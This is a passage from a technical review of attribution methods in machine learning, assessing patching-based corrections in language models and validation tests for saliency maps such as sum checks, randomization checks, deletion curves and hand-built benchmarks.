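According to Zhang and Wang, most of the error comes from the network's response after the patch rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction.

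This comparison is unfair to local corrections. Let z be a neuron's input, f its activation function and h the rest of the network, so that the output is h(f(z)). The chain rule gives the curvature as

h′ · f″ + h″ · (f′)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang's local correction uses f″ without the slope h′, which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the output. The correction could therefore fail badly even if the rest of the network were linear.

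Their error figures suggest that the local part matters a great deal for neurons. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, since the output is the activation function applied to the input. But in Pythia-2.8B, attribution patching had a median error of 35 percent at the input and 6 percent at the output. Only the activation function lies between the two points, so it must account for most of the difference. Estimating the effect at the neuron's output is a remedy that takes little computation, and it follows the same logic as Kramár and colleagues' softmax fix.

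For attention heads, Zhang and Wang patch the output, which comes after the softmax, so the error there comes from later parts of the network, as they claim.

### Measured errors

One HVP correction lowered the error of the typical attention head by 72 to 90 percent across four small models. The results were less consistent for the heads with the largest effects, which researchers usually care about more. The next table gives the mean error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the greater-than task, the model must complete a range of years with a later year, and in the factual task it must supply facts such as the location of a landmark.

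| Model and task | Attribution patching | One HVP | Five-step HVP | IG, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
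| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

Five steps worked well for IOI in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error, but the additional steps fixed this.

Both IG and the multi-step correction should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. On the factual tasks with Gemma-2-2B, they agree to within 0.1 points, but both miss the measured effects by about 41 percent. On the same tasks with Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five removed almost none of the error, although the bound on the remainder falls by a factor of 25. This suggests that the remaining error has some cause other than curvature, but Zhang and Wang do not identify one.

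The corrections can change which heads are judged to belong to a mechanism. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, 0.765, but attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. One HVP correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Attribution patching had already found the other 19 of the top 20 heads on this task, so the correction added only this one.

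The comparisons with earlier methods are less dependable. GIM was worse than attribution patching on nearly every task in the main comparison. In a smaller comparison, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error for heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent, while AtP\* lowered it to 2.9 and one HVP to 1.0. Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\*, and their description of it differs from Kramár and colleagues'. For example, they describe applying GradDrop to components whose activations change region, instead of to one layer at a time. They left out RelP because it scores different units.

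They also used MIB, a 2025 benchmark for methods that locate circuits, meaning sets of components and connections that produce a behavior. MIB builds circuits of increasing size from the connections with the highest scores and measures how much of the model's performance each circuit recovers. The IG column moves all components together:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | IG | One HVP | Five-step HVP |
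|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.94 |

Higher is better on this measure, but a value above 1 means that the circuits outperformed the full model on the task, on average, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer. MIB therefore also measures the distance between the circuit's behavior and the model's. On the IOI task with Gemma, IG did best by a wide margin on the first measure, and plain attribution patching did best on the second. In the other five settings, the five-step correction outperformed both methods on both measures.

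### What the corrections cost

Zhang and Wang tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, mostly with prompts that differ in a single token. They report that isolated IG would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 2 to 29 hours for one HVP correction. The more important comparison is with activation patching, which gives the exact answer with one forward pass per component and takes less computation than a separate HVP for each component.

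Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed several methods on IOI in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The times are per layer:

| Method | Neurons corrected or measured | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0 | 0.3 |
| One HVP | 256 | 18.7 |
| Five-step HVP | 256 | 169 |
| Activation patching | 14,336 | 125 |

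The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly, partly because many activation patches ran in one batch while the HVPs ran one at a time. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, a single HVP took as long as about 15 exact measurements.

### Correcting estimates with exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang therefore use exact measurements of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, appeared in October 2026, four months after the HVP paper. The two papers share two authors and both circulated as preprints, though the later one cites the earlier as a NeurIPS conference paper. Independent groups have not yet confirmed either method's results.

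On a single prompt, the estimates for many components are often wrong in the same direction. Guided-AP measures 64 neurons in a layer, chosen to cover both small and large estimates. It adds the median of their errors to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons, then measures the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates. For example, if five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03. Adding the mean, about 0.20, would make most estimates worse.

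On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 percent on IOI, 26 percent on factual completion and 20 percent on subject-verb agreement, compared with spending the same running time on measuring the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14 to 18 percent. When checked against higher-precision calculations, the reductions for Gemma were smaller, at 10 to 23 percent.

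The sample has to represent the unmeasured neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled for Gemma on the IOI task. The correction also helps mainly with the many neurons that have small effects. Both Guided-AP and the comparison method identified the ten most important neurons almost perfectly, so the correction adds little for a researcher who only wants to find those neurons.

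A second version uses errors that recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and used it to correct the head's average effect on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this lowered the error in these averages by 75 percent for Qwen3-8B and 79 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Both reductions are relative to uncorrected attribution patching, an easier comparison than the one used for single prompts.

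The correction didn't help on every task. On IOI, it raised the error of the averages by 52 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, probably because Zhang and colleagues measured each head on the prompts where its estimates were largest, and errors on those prompts may not be typical. They found no clear gain on subject-verb agreement. Where the correction did help, they project that an analysis needs roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saves more work than the initial measurements took.

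### Patching components together

All these corrections aim at the same target, the effect of patching one component while the rest of the model starts from its clean state. Researchers usually want to know more than this, because a circuit consists of many components. For a set of components patched together, the second-order expansion is

change in output ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Gᵢᵢ + Σ Gᵢⱼ (over pairs i < j)

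The attribution-patching estimate for component i is gᵢ, and Gᵢᵢ is the curvature along that component's own patch. The off-diagonal term Gᵢⱼ measures how patching component j changes the slope for component i. HVP corrections supply the diagonal terms. The off-diagonal terms don't affect the result of patching a single component, so even exact measurements of single-patch effects contain no information about them.

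Two small models show what this can hide. In both, components a and b equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one:

| Output | Patch a | Patch b | Sum | Patch both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a·b | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| a + b − a·b | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The output needs both components in the first model, but either one is enough in the second, where each backs up the other. In both models, the output is linear in each component separately, so every diagonal term is zero. Attribution patching therefore predicts all four single effects exactly, leaving no error for an HVP or Guided-AP to correct. But a researcher who kept only the components with nonzero effects would find no circuit in the second model.

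GPT-2 has backups of this kind for IOI. Some attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output, and others take over when the name movers stop working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that disabling the three main name movers changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28. Disabling these three and their backups, eleven heads in all, changed it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67). For random sets of eleven heads, the sum of the individual effects roughly matched the effect of disabling them together. Interactions are therefore concentrated among heads that do the same job, which are the ones a researcher would want to find.

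*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads. Three heads had almost no effect alone but contributed in pairs. One of them, head 11 in layer 4, had the seventh-largest individual effect in Zhang and Wang's experiment. The two experiments used different prompts and sets of heads, and a head's individual effect can depend on both.

### Noising and denoising give different answers

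Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that even a single patch involves an interaction. They treat the component as one feature and everything that bypasses it as the other. Denoising measures the component's effect while the bypass has its contrasting value, and noising measures it while the bypass has its clean value. The difference between the two is the four-corner difference from the first section:

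noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In the backup model above, restoring a alone raises the output by 1, while removing it alone has no effect, so the interaction is −1. In the model a·b, restoring a alone has no effect, while removing it alone lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is +1.

In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The rank correlation was 0.996. For indirect object identification (IOI), it was 0.92 when the contrasting prompt swapped the two names and 0.51 when that prompt differed more from the clean one. With the more different prompt, the correlation fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used exact patching throughout, so better gradient estimates would not bring the two rankings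 closer together.

They prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component moves, how far the bypass moves, and the largest curvature between the runs. A contrasting prompt that is similar to the original therefore makes the ranking more stable, but it also limits the attribution to the few things that still differ between the prompts.

Noising or denoising alone can miss important heads. In GPT-2, noising misses the backup name movers. Denoising the heads that detect repeated names has almost no effect, because those heads matter only when other heads are also working.

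### Why accurate single effects do not establish a circuit

The October paper directly compares diagonal and off-diagonal terms, although it does so to explain noise in another estimator. For each head, Zhang and colleagues squared the off-diagonal terms, added them up, took the square root and divided by the size of the diagonal term. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, the median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152. With 1,151 other heads, a ratio of 77 means that a typical off-diagonal term is 2.3 times as large as the diagonal one. The corrections therefore address the smaller part of the curvature.

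One Hessian-vector product with component i's patch gives its off-diagonal terms with every other component, so 1,152 products would be enough for 1,152 heads. Zhang and Wang say instead that the number of products would grow with the square of the number of components. Even 1,152 products take a lot of computation, and they cover only pairs at the clean evaluation point. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the exact effect of a joint patch equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million such subsets.

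A shortcut in Zhang and Wang's appendix risks mixing diagonal and off-diagonal terms. It patches all components in a single HVP and reads each component's correction from the result, but component i's part of that product contains Gᵢᵢ plus its off-diagonal terms with all the others. In the model a·b, this would change the estimate for a from −1, the correct single effect, to −1/2. The new scores would add up to the joint effect of −1 but would no longer be single effects. The compute figures for the main results count two backward passes per head, which suggests that those results came from separate products.

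Both papers acknowledge that accurate single effects do not validate a circuit. Zhang and Wang say that the off-diagonal terms do not affect the ranking of components, which is true when components are ranked by their single effects. But researchers use such rankings to choose sets of components. They usually test a circuit by patching everything outside it at once, so the result depends on interactions that the ranking leaves out.

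One alternative is to include interactions in the scores. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) averages each component's effect over sets of components patched together, and holds certain later parts of the model at their clean values so that those parts cannot compensate. It says that first-order approximations discard interactions altogether. These approximations do lack a separate interaction term, but in the model a·b the two first-order scores count the interaction twice.

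The joint effect of disabling attention heads in GPT-2 can differ greatly from the sum of their individual effects. Vaidvanathan and colleagues disabled the 26 heads of the known IOI circuit, which lowered the model's preference for the correct name by about 4.7. Disabling all 144 of the model's heads lowered it by only 3.7.

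## Validation by sums, sanity checks and feature removal

A researcher can check the estimated effect of one component of a language model by patching it, but no equally accepted measurement exists for a heat map over the pixels of a photograph. Different methods often produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment by Krishna and colleagues, with six methods and four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers have therefore developed tests that do not require knowing the correct scores. They add up the scores, scramble the model to see whether the scores change, or remove the highest-scoring features and measure the effect on the output.

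### Checking the sum

Because IG is complete, a wrong sum means there is an error in the calculation, usually too few steps along the line. The check can also expose a mistake in a formula. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives the IG score for a linear model as half the weight times the feature's change, and *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) includes the same half. For the model 2x between 0 and 3, this formula gives 3, but the output rises by 6. The slope is 2 along the whole line, so its average is also 2, and the formula shouldn't halve it. The mistake does little harm in either paper, because halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

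A wrong sum is evidence against a method only if the method is supposed to be complete. Occlusion scores need not add up to the change in output, but each one correctly measures how much the output falls when that feature alone is reset.

A correct sum is weak evidence that the individual scores are correct. Randomly shuffling a photograph's IG scores among its pixels would not change their sum. Ecologists encountered a milder form of this problem when the contributions of particular vital rates contained errors even though the sums were nearly perfect.

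### Ranking methods by attribution error

Cui and Fan nevertheless propose to judge methods by the sum. Their attribution error is the gap between the total of the scores and the change in output:

error = | Σᵢ scoreᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′)) |

Cui and Fan want a check on the sum of the attributions to replace both comparisons with human annotations and tests that remove features. Comparisons with annotations rely on the assumption that the network processes a picture as people do, and removing features breaks up the relationships between them. Checking the sum avoids both problems, and Cui and Fan hold that a sufficiently small error is good reason to believe that a method works.

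Cui and Fan applied the measure to DETR, a network that draws boxes around objects, on 1,194 everyday photographs. They compared IG with ODAM, which multiplies the activations of an intermediate layer by their gradients and so amounts to IG with a single step. For the class probability, ODAM's error was 0.98. The error of IG was 0.27 when it used the same layer as ODAM and 0.03 when it used a later one. An error of 0.27 is large, since a probability can't change by more than 1, and it remained even with 256 steps per image and 2,000 for the worst cases. Because IG is complete in theory, the error must come from unfinished integration, which is what the measure is properly used to detect.

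Checking the sum can also show where a method loses part of the total. LayerCAM, a relative of ODAM, discards negative gradients. In the first of an image classifier's five stages, its error was 288. Keeping the negative gradients lowered the error to 9.3, and IG with 256 steps lowered it to 0.18.

Ranking methods this way is harder to justify. Cui and Fan themselves concede that ODAM and their version of IG have different baselines, so that comparing their errors is not strictly appropriate. Even with a shared baseline, two methods with zero error can disagree about which feature matters more. For f = 0.2·x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (1,1), with a zero baseline, the output is 1.2:

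| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum | Attribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, exact | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Equal shares for all features | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| IG, 20 steps | 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

IG ranks x₂ above x₁, while the Shapley value does the reverse. The third method gives every feature an equal share of the change in output, regardless of how the model uses it. The shares always add up to that change, so the method's error is zero for every model and input, and a ranking by attribution error would place it above IG with 20 steps.

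### Scrambling the model

An edge detector marks the outlines in a photograph without using a network, yet its output can look much like a heat map. This led Adebayo and colleagues to devise two tests of whether popular heat maps depend on the network they are meant to explain.

The parameter test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the attribution maps before and after. The main version starts at the output layer and works toward the input, which took 17 stages for the image classifier Inception v3.

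The label test trains a second network of the same design on the same images with shuffled labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they classified more than 95 percent of the training images according to the shuffled labels, which was possible only by memorization. On new images, the networks did no better than guessing. A map that looks the same for both the original network and the one trained on shuffled labels can't explain how the original relates images to labels.

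Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but sets negative values to zero each time they pass backward through a ReLU. It failed the parameter test because its maps hardly changed even when every layer had random parameters.

The result for gradient times input and IG depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps before and after randomization. A bird was still visible in the maps after they randomized several blocks of the network, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the scores stayed high. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

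Both methods multiply a slope by a feature's value or its change, and randomizing the model's weights affects only the slope. Suppose three pixels have values of 5, 1 and 0 and slopes of 2, −1 and 3, so gradient times input gives 10, −1 and 0. If random weights change the slopes to −1, 2 and −2, the scores become −5, 2 and 0. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 if signs are ignored, because the pixels keep their order, but −1 if signs are included, because the order reverses. The correlation of 1 comes from the image itself, since a black pixel, with value 0, scores zero whatever the weights are.

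Failing the randomization test with signs included is serious, at least when the randomization has changed what the network computes, because a map that stays the same when the network loses everything it learned can't show what it learned. Passing shows only that the map responds to the weights. For example, a method that multiplied every IG score by −1 would present evidence for a class as evidence against it, but its rank correlations before and after randomization would be the same as IG's.

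### Objections to the randomization test

The result of a sanity check can depend on the task as well as the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different for a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the check, so it gave no reason to prefer one to the other.

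Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. One problem is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch and includes their covariance as a factor. Two maps of independent noise have near-zero covariance and therefore near-zero SSIM, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients of ReLU networks vary almost like noise from pixel to pixel, so a low SSIM may reflect noise in the maps rather than sensitivity to what the network learned.

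The other problem is that randomizing from the top preserves much of the network's behavior. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain sky, the sky cannot affect the output whatever the upper layers' weights are, so a faithful map should give it zero both before and after randomization. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times another, each is multiplied by a random weight drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero, and the larger one's contribution is positive. The smaller one's contribution exceeds it only about 3 percent of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomizing that layer may hardly change the output, in which case the map should hardly change either.

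Binder and colleagues noticed these problems with the randomization test because its results conflicted with those of another test. In that test, on 1,000 photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found regions that mattered more to the output than those found by gradients, gradient times input or IG, although they had done worse on the randomization test. The conflict doesn't show which test is right, because blurring is only one way to remove a region, a limitation Binder and colleagues accept. They recommend using the randomization test as a pass-or-fail check, but not to compare methods that pass.

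Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still run the test, but they don't agree on how to measure similarity. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the absolute rank correlation and treats low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the test can't establish. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but keeps the absolute rank correlation. Binder and colleagues' point about surviving activations also applies to that measure, and they specifically warn against dropping the signs.

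The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of a classifier and compared maps from a variant of LRP before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and a comparison of edge directions gave 0.99, so the method looked insensitive to the weights by those measures, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. The paper uses the test as one diagnostic among several and acknowledges the objections to it.

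In July 2026, *qZACH-ViT* reported the opposite pattern for a medical imaging network that produces its own heat map. After full randomization, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their top tenths was 0.109, barely above the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are positive and fairly even. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 although their rankings are opposite. IG's maps changed the most of any method tested, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

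### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests change the input to the trained network, rather than scrambling the network into a model that nobody would use. The deletion tests described earlier remove features from highest score to lowest, while insertion tests start with every feature removed and restore them in the same order. The area under the curve of the network's outputs should be small for deletion and large for insertion.

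Both tests can refute a claim that certain pixels support a prediction. If removing those pixels leaves the output unchanged, the prediction did not need them, at least while the others remained. A steep fall in the output is harder to interpret because the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that blanking isolated pixels across a picture lowers the output by more than the loss of their information explains. A noisy map may therefore score well because its top pixels are scattered. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) tested two networks and found that the output initially fell faster with IG than with the other methods, then stagnated. They connect this with adversarial examples, in which small changes mislead a network without removing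 the object.

Researchers now also train attribution methods on the tests used to validate them. *Learn to Rank* (2026) turns the deletion and insertion scores into a smooth training objective and optimizes it. A good score then shows that the training worked, but it is no longer independent evidence for the explanation.

### The replacement value is a baseline

A network needs a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. *Less is More* (2025), for example, uses zero. The replacement value plays the same role as the baseline in IG, and a deletion test can favor a method that uses the same value as its baseline.

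In the investment example, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, IG ranked the first investment higher from a baseline of nothing invested and the second higher from a baseline of $99,000 and nothing. The table shows what remains of the predicted $115,000 after the first removal, where lower is better:

| Replacement values | Remove first investment | Remove second investment |
|---|---|---|
| $0 and $0 | $10,000 | $105,000 |
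| $99,000 and $0 | $113,950 | $105,000 |

Each version of IG does better than the other on the deletion test that uses its own baseline. This holds for all linear models. Replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, and this drop equals the feature's IG score with r as the baseline. The deletion curve is lowest when the features with the largest drops are removed first, which is the order given by those IG scores. The test therefore can't show which baseline is better, because designing it already requires choosing one.

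Picard and colleagues draw a similar contrast and prove the first half of it. For a linear model, when removed features are replaced with zero, gradient times input, IG with a zero baseline and occlusion all give the best possible deletion score. They also claim that the plain gradient is best when removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, but their proof has the direction wrong. This noise averages 1/2, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the output on average, and ranking by the gradient gives the highest curve instead of the lowest. Their broader point still holds, because the best order depends on the weights alone with added noise, but on the weights times the feature values with zeros.

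### How rankings change with the replacement

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement for removed features matters in real networks, using more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 classifier. Their paper appeared in December 2025 but is dated June 2024. The main comparison covered 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements, including constant colors, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions of the image with some frequencies removed. Under the deletion test, the ranking of the methods varied greatly with the replacement. The ranking was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a different type of network, with 6,000 explanations and nine replacements.

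Insertion gave a more stable ranking on ResNet50, but that stability is probably misleading because it may reflect how the network handles unusual pictures. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered picture was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from pictures unlike the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. An insertion test begins with a picture made entirely of replacement values, so a method can score well by quickly making that picture look normal to the network, whichever replacement the analyst chose.

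Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more consistent ranking. In a test of 12 methods and 10 replacements, Picard and colleagues found that the combined measure still depended on the replacement. They attribute the earlier, more favorable result to replacements that removed less information.

A good replacement for part of an image should remove information without making the image abnormal. Picard and colleagues found that ordinary replacements do better at one of these goals by doing worse at the other. Even an image made only of replacement values often led the network to predict a class confidently. Filling the gap with a realistic generated background does not solve the problem. If a network recognizes huskies by the snow behind them, a generator will replace that snow with more snow, and the snow will wrongly appear unimportant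 in the test.

Their solution constructs an image for each network that makes the activations just before its last layer as close to zero as possible. Using this image removed more information than other replacements while keeping pictures closer to the training data. This makes the deletion test more sensible, but the image is still a choice of baseline. It defines absence as an input that produces no activity at one layer, while a user who wants to know how a husky differs from a wolf is looking for a different comparison.

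### Retraining after removal

A network may do badly on altered pictures because the alteration removed important information or because the network was never trained on such pictures. Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019 and proposed remove and retrain (ROAR). The analyst replaces the highest-scoring features in every training and test example, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on examples with the same kind of alteration, a fall in accuracy suggests that the removed features carried information that the remaining ones cannot supply.

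When features are removed and the model is retrained, the resulting accuracy depends on the data and the new network. Suppose two features are exact copies of a yes-or-no label, and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that feature. If the labels are evenly divided, replacing the feature with a constant lowers the original model's accuracy from 100 to 50 percent. After retraining, accuracy returns to 100 percent because the new model uses the second copy. The correct attribution then looks no better than one that gives all the credit to an irrelevant feature.

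The pattern of removed features can also reveal the class. If a method marks the left side of every cat picture and the right side of every dog picture, the retrained network can tell cats from dogs by which side is blank. Retraining is therefore better for finding out which features a task requires than for checking an explanation of an existing model.

### Redundant and jointly acting features

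Removing features one at a time misses features that can replace each other, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. For f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1,1), where removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Deletion curves partly avoid this problem because they keep earlier features out while removing later ones. Adding a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores shows how far that helps. At (1,1,1), the outputs after each step are:

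| Order of the features | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |

Deletion correctly scores the first order best but gives the other two the same score, even though the last one ranks the irrelevant feature x₃ first. Restoring x₁ alone brings back the full output, so insertion gives the second order a perfect score even though it ranks x₃ above x₂.

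Features that work only together create the opposite error. Cui and Fan give the example of a couple who have a child. Without the man there would be no child, so a removal test would assign him the whole contribution. It would assign the woman the whole contribution too, and the two would add up to two children. This is a fair objection to treating removal effects as shares, but each effect still correctly describes what would happen without that parent. An attribution that gave the man all the credit would pass a test of the sum alone.

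Removing pairs as well as single features reveals both problems, as joint patching did for the two small models in the previous section. But testing every pair of pixels in a 10,000-pixel photograph would take about 50 million runs of the network, and could still miss substitutes that involve larger groups.

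## Validation by known answers and direct intervention

A researcher can avoid some problems of removal tests by building a model whose design determines the correct scores. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of such models, each for testing a single kind of behavior, much as a unit test checks one part of a program.

### Networks built by hand

Most of the tests use ten features. In the simplest, the network outputs a weighted sum, and all seven attribution methods that Lee and colleagues tried had almost no error. In harder tests, the features interact, cancel each other or combine by logical rules such as AND. Lee and colleagues set the weights of these networks by hand, and also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same data for comparison. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores on 1,000 inputs, averaged over five trials, for three tests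 with joint effects:

| Method | Interaction, hand-built | Interaction, trained | Cancellation, hand-built | Cancellation, trained | AND, hand-built | AND, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.066 |
| Shapley value, sampled | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.010 | 0.045 |

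The gradient methods did better than Shapley values on the hand-built interaction network and worse on the hand-built cancellation network. On the trained interaction networks, the errors varied so much between trials that they are little evidence of which method is better. Trained networks also only approximate the intended function, so the intended scores may not be correct for them.

Tests with known answers are especially useful for exposing mistakes in software. In one test, some features add the same amount to every class's score, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so their attributions should be zero. Captum, a popular software library, includes a version of DeepLIFT that had an average error of 62.9 on this test. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalization step that Captum applied to the wrong output, and correcting this reduced the error to zero.

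They also fine-tuned a small language model to reply with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". Removing one token at a time gave this word a score of 1.00 on a scale where 1 is ideal. Sampled Shapley values gave it 0.67 and IG gave it 0.04. Lee and colleagues suspect that IG's straight-line path is unsuitable for text because no real token lies between two others. On a version of the model they had fine-tuned less aggressively, no method gave the word more than 0.08.

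### The order of removal

In the interaction test, a binary feature c determines the weight of a second feature x. Suppose the weight is 1 when c is 0 and 3 when c is 1. The output is 0 at the baseline (0,0) and 3 when x and c are both 1. Starting from the baseline, changing x alone raises the output by 1 and changing c alone has no effect, so the remaining 2 is due to the interaction.

Lee and colleagues define the correct scores by setting features to zero in a fixed order. In this test they remove x first, which lowers the output from 3 to 0. Removing c then changes nothing, so x gets 3 and c gets 0. If they removed c first, c would get 2 and x would get 1.

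In the cancellation test, they do remove c first. Suppose x adds 1 to the output unless c cancels it. The output is 0 when both are present. Removing c raises it to 1, so c scores −1, and removing x lowers it back to 0, so x scores 1. With the other order, both scores would be 0. The table shows how much depends on this choice (the score of x comes first):

| Test | x removed first | c removed first | Shapley value | IG, hand-built network |
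|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 3 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| Cancellation | 0 and 0 | 1 and −1 | 1/2 and −1/2 | 0 and 0 |

IG would have had no error in either test if Lee and colleagues had removed x first in both, and would have been wrong in both if they had removed c first. They attribute IG's failure on the cancellation test to zero gradients. This correctly explains its scores, but whether those scores count as a failure depends on the order of removal.

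IG's perfect result on the interaction test also depends on how the hand-built network behaves when c is between 0 and 1, which never happens in the data. The smooth function x·(1 + 2c) gives the same outputs as the network whenever c is 0 or 1, but IG splits this function's interaction equally between the two inputs, giving x a score of 2 and c a score of 1.

For the AND test, Lee and colleagues use another rule, giving equal shares to the features that differ from an all-true or all-false input. *Regional Explanations* (2026) uses synthetic models and credits each term in full to every feature in it. A benchmark with planted interactions therefore tests agreement with a particular way of dividing each interaction among its features. Measuring the four-corner difference would avoid this problem but would still depend on the baseline.

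Using zero as the baseline also undermines another of Lee and colleagues' tests. They say, for example, that a good method should give a nonzero score to a heart rate of 0, which is highly relevant to a patient's risk. But they calculate the correct score by setting the feature to zero, which doesn't change a heart rate that is already 0, so its "correct" score is 0. IG had no error on the hand-built version of this test, but that doesn't show that it can handle meaningful zeros.

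### Should a suppressor score zero?

Even when the model is fully known, researchers disagree about whether scores should describe the model or the data. The dispute centers on suppressors, features that on their own carry no information about the target but help a model cancel noise in other features.

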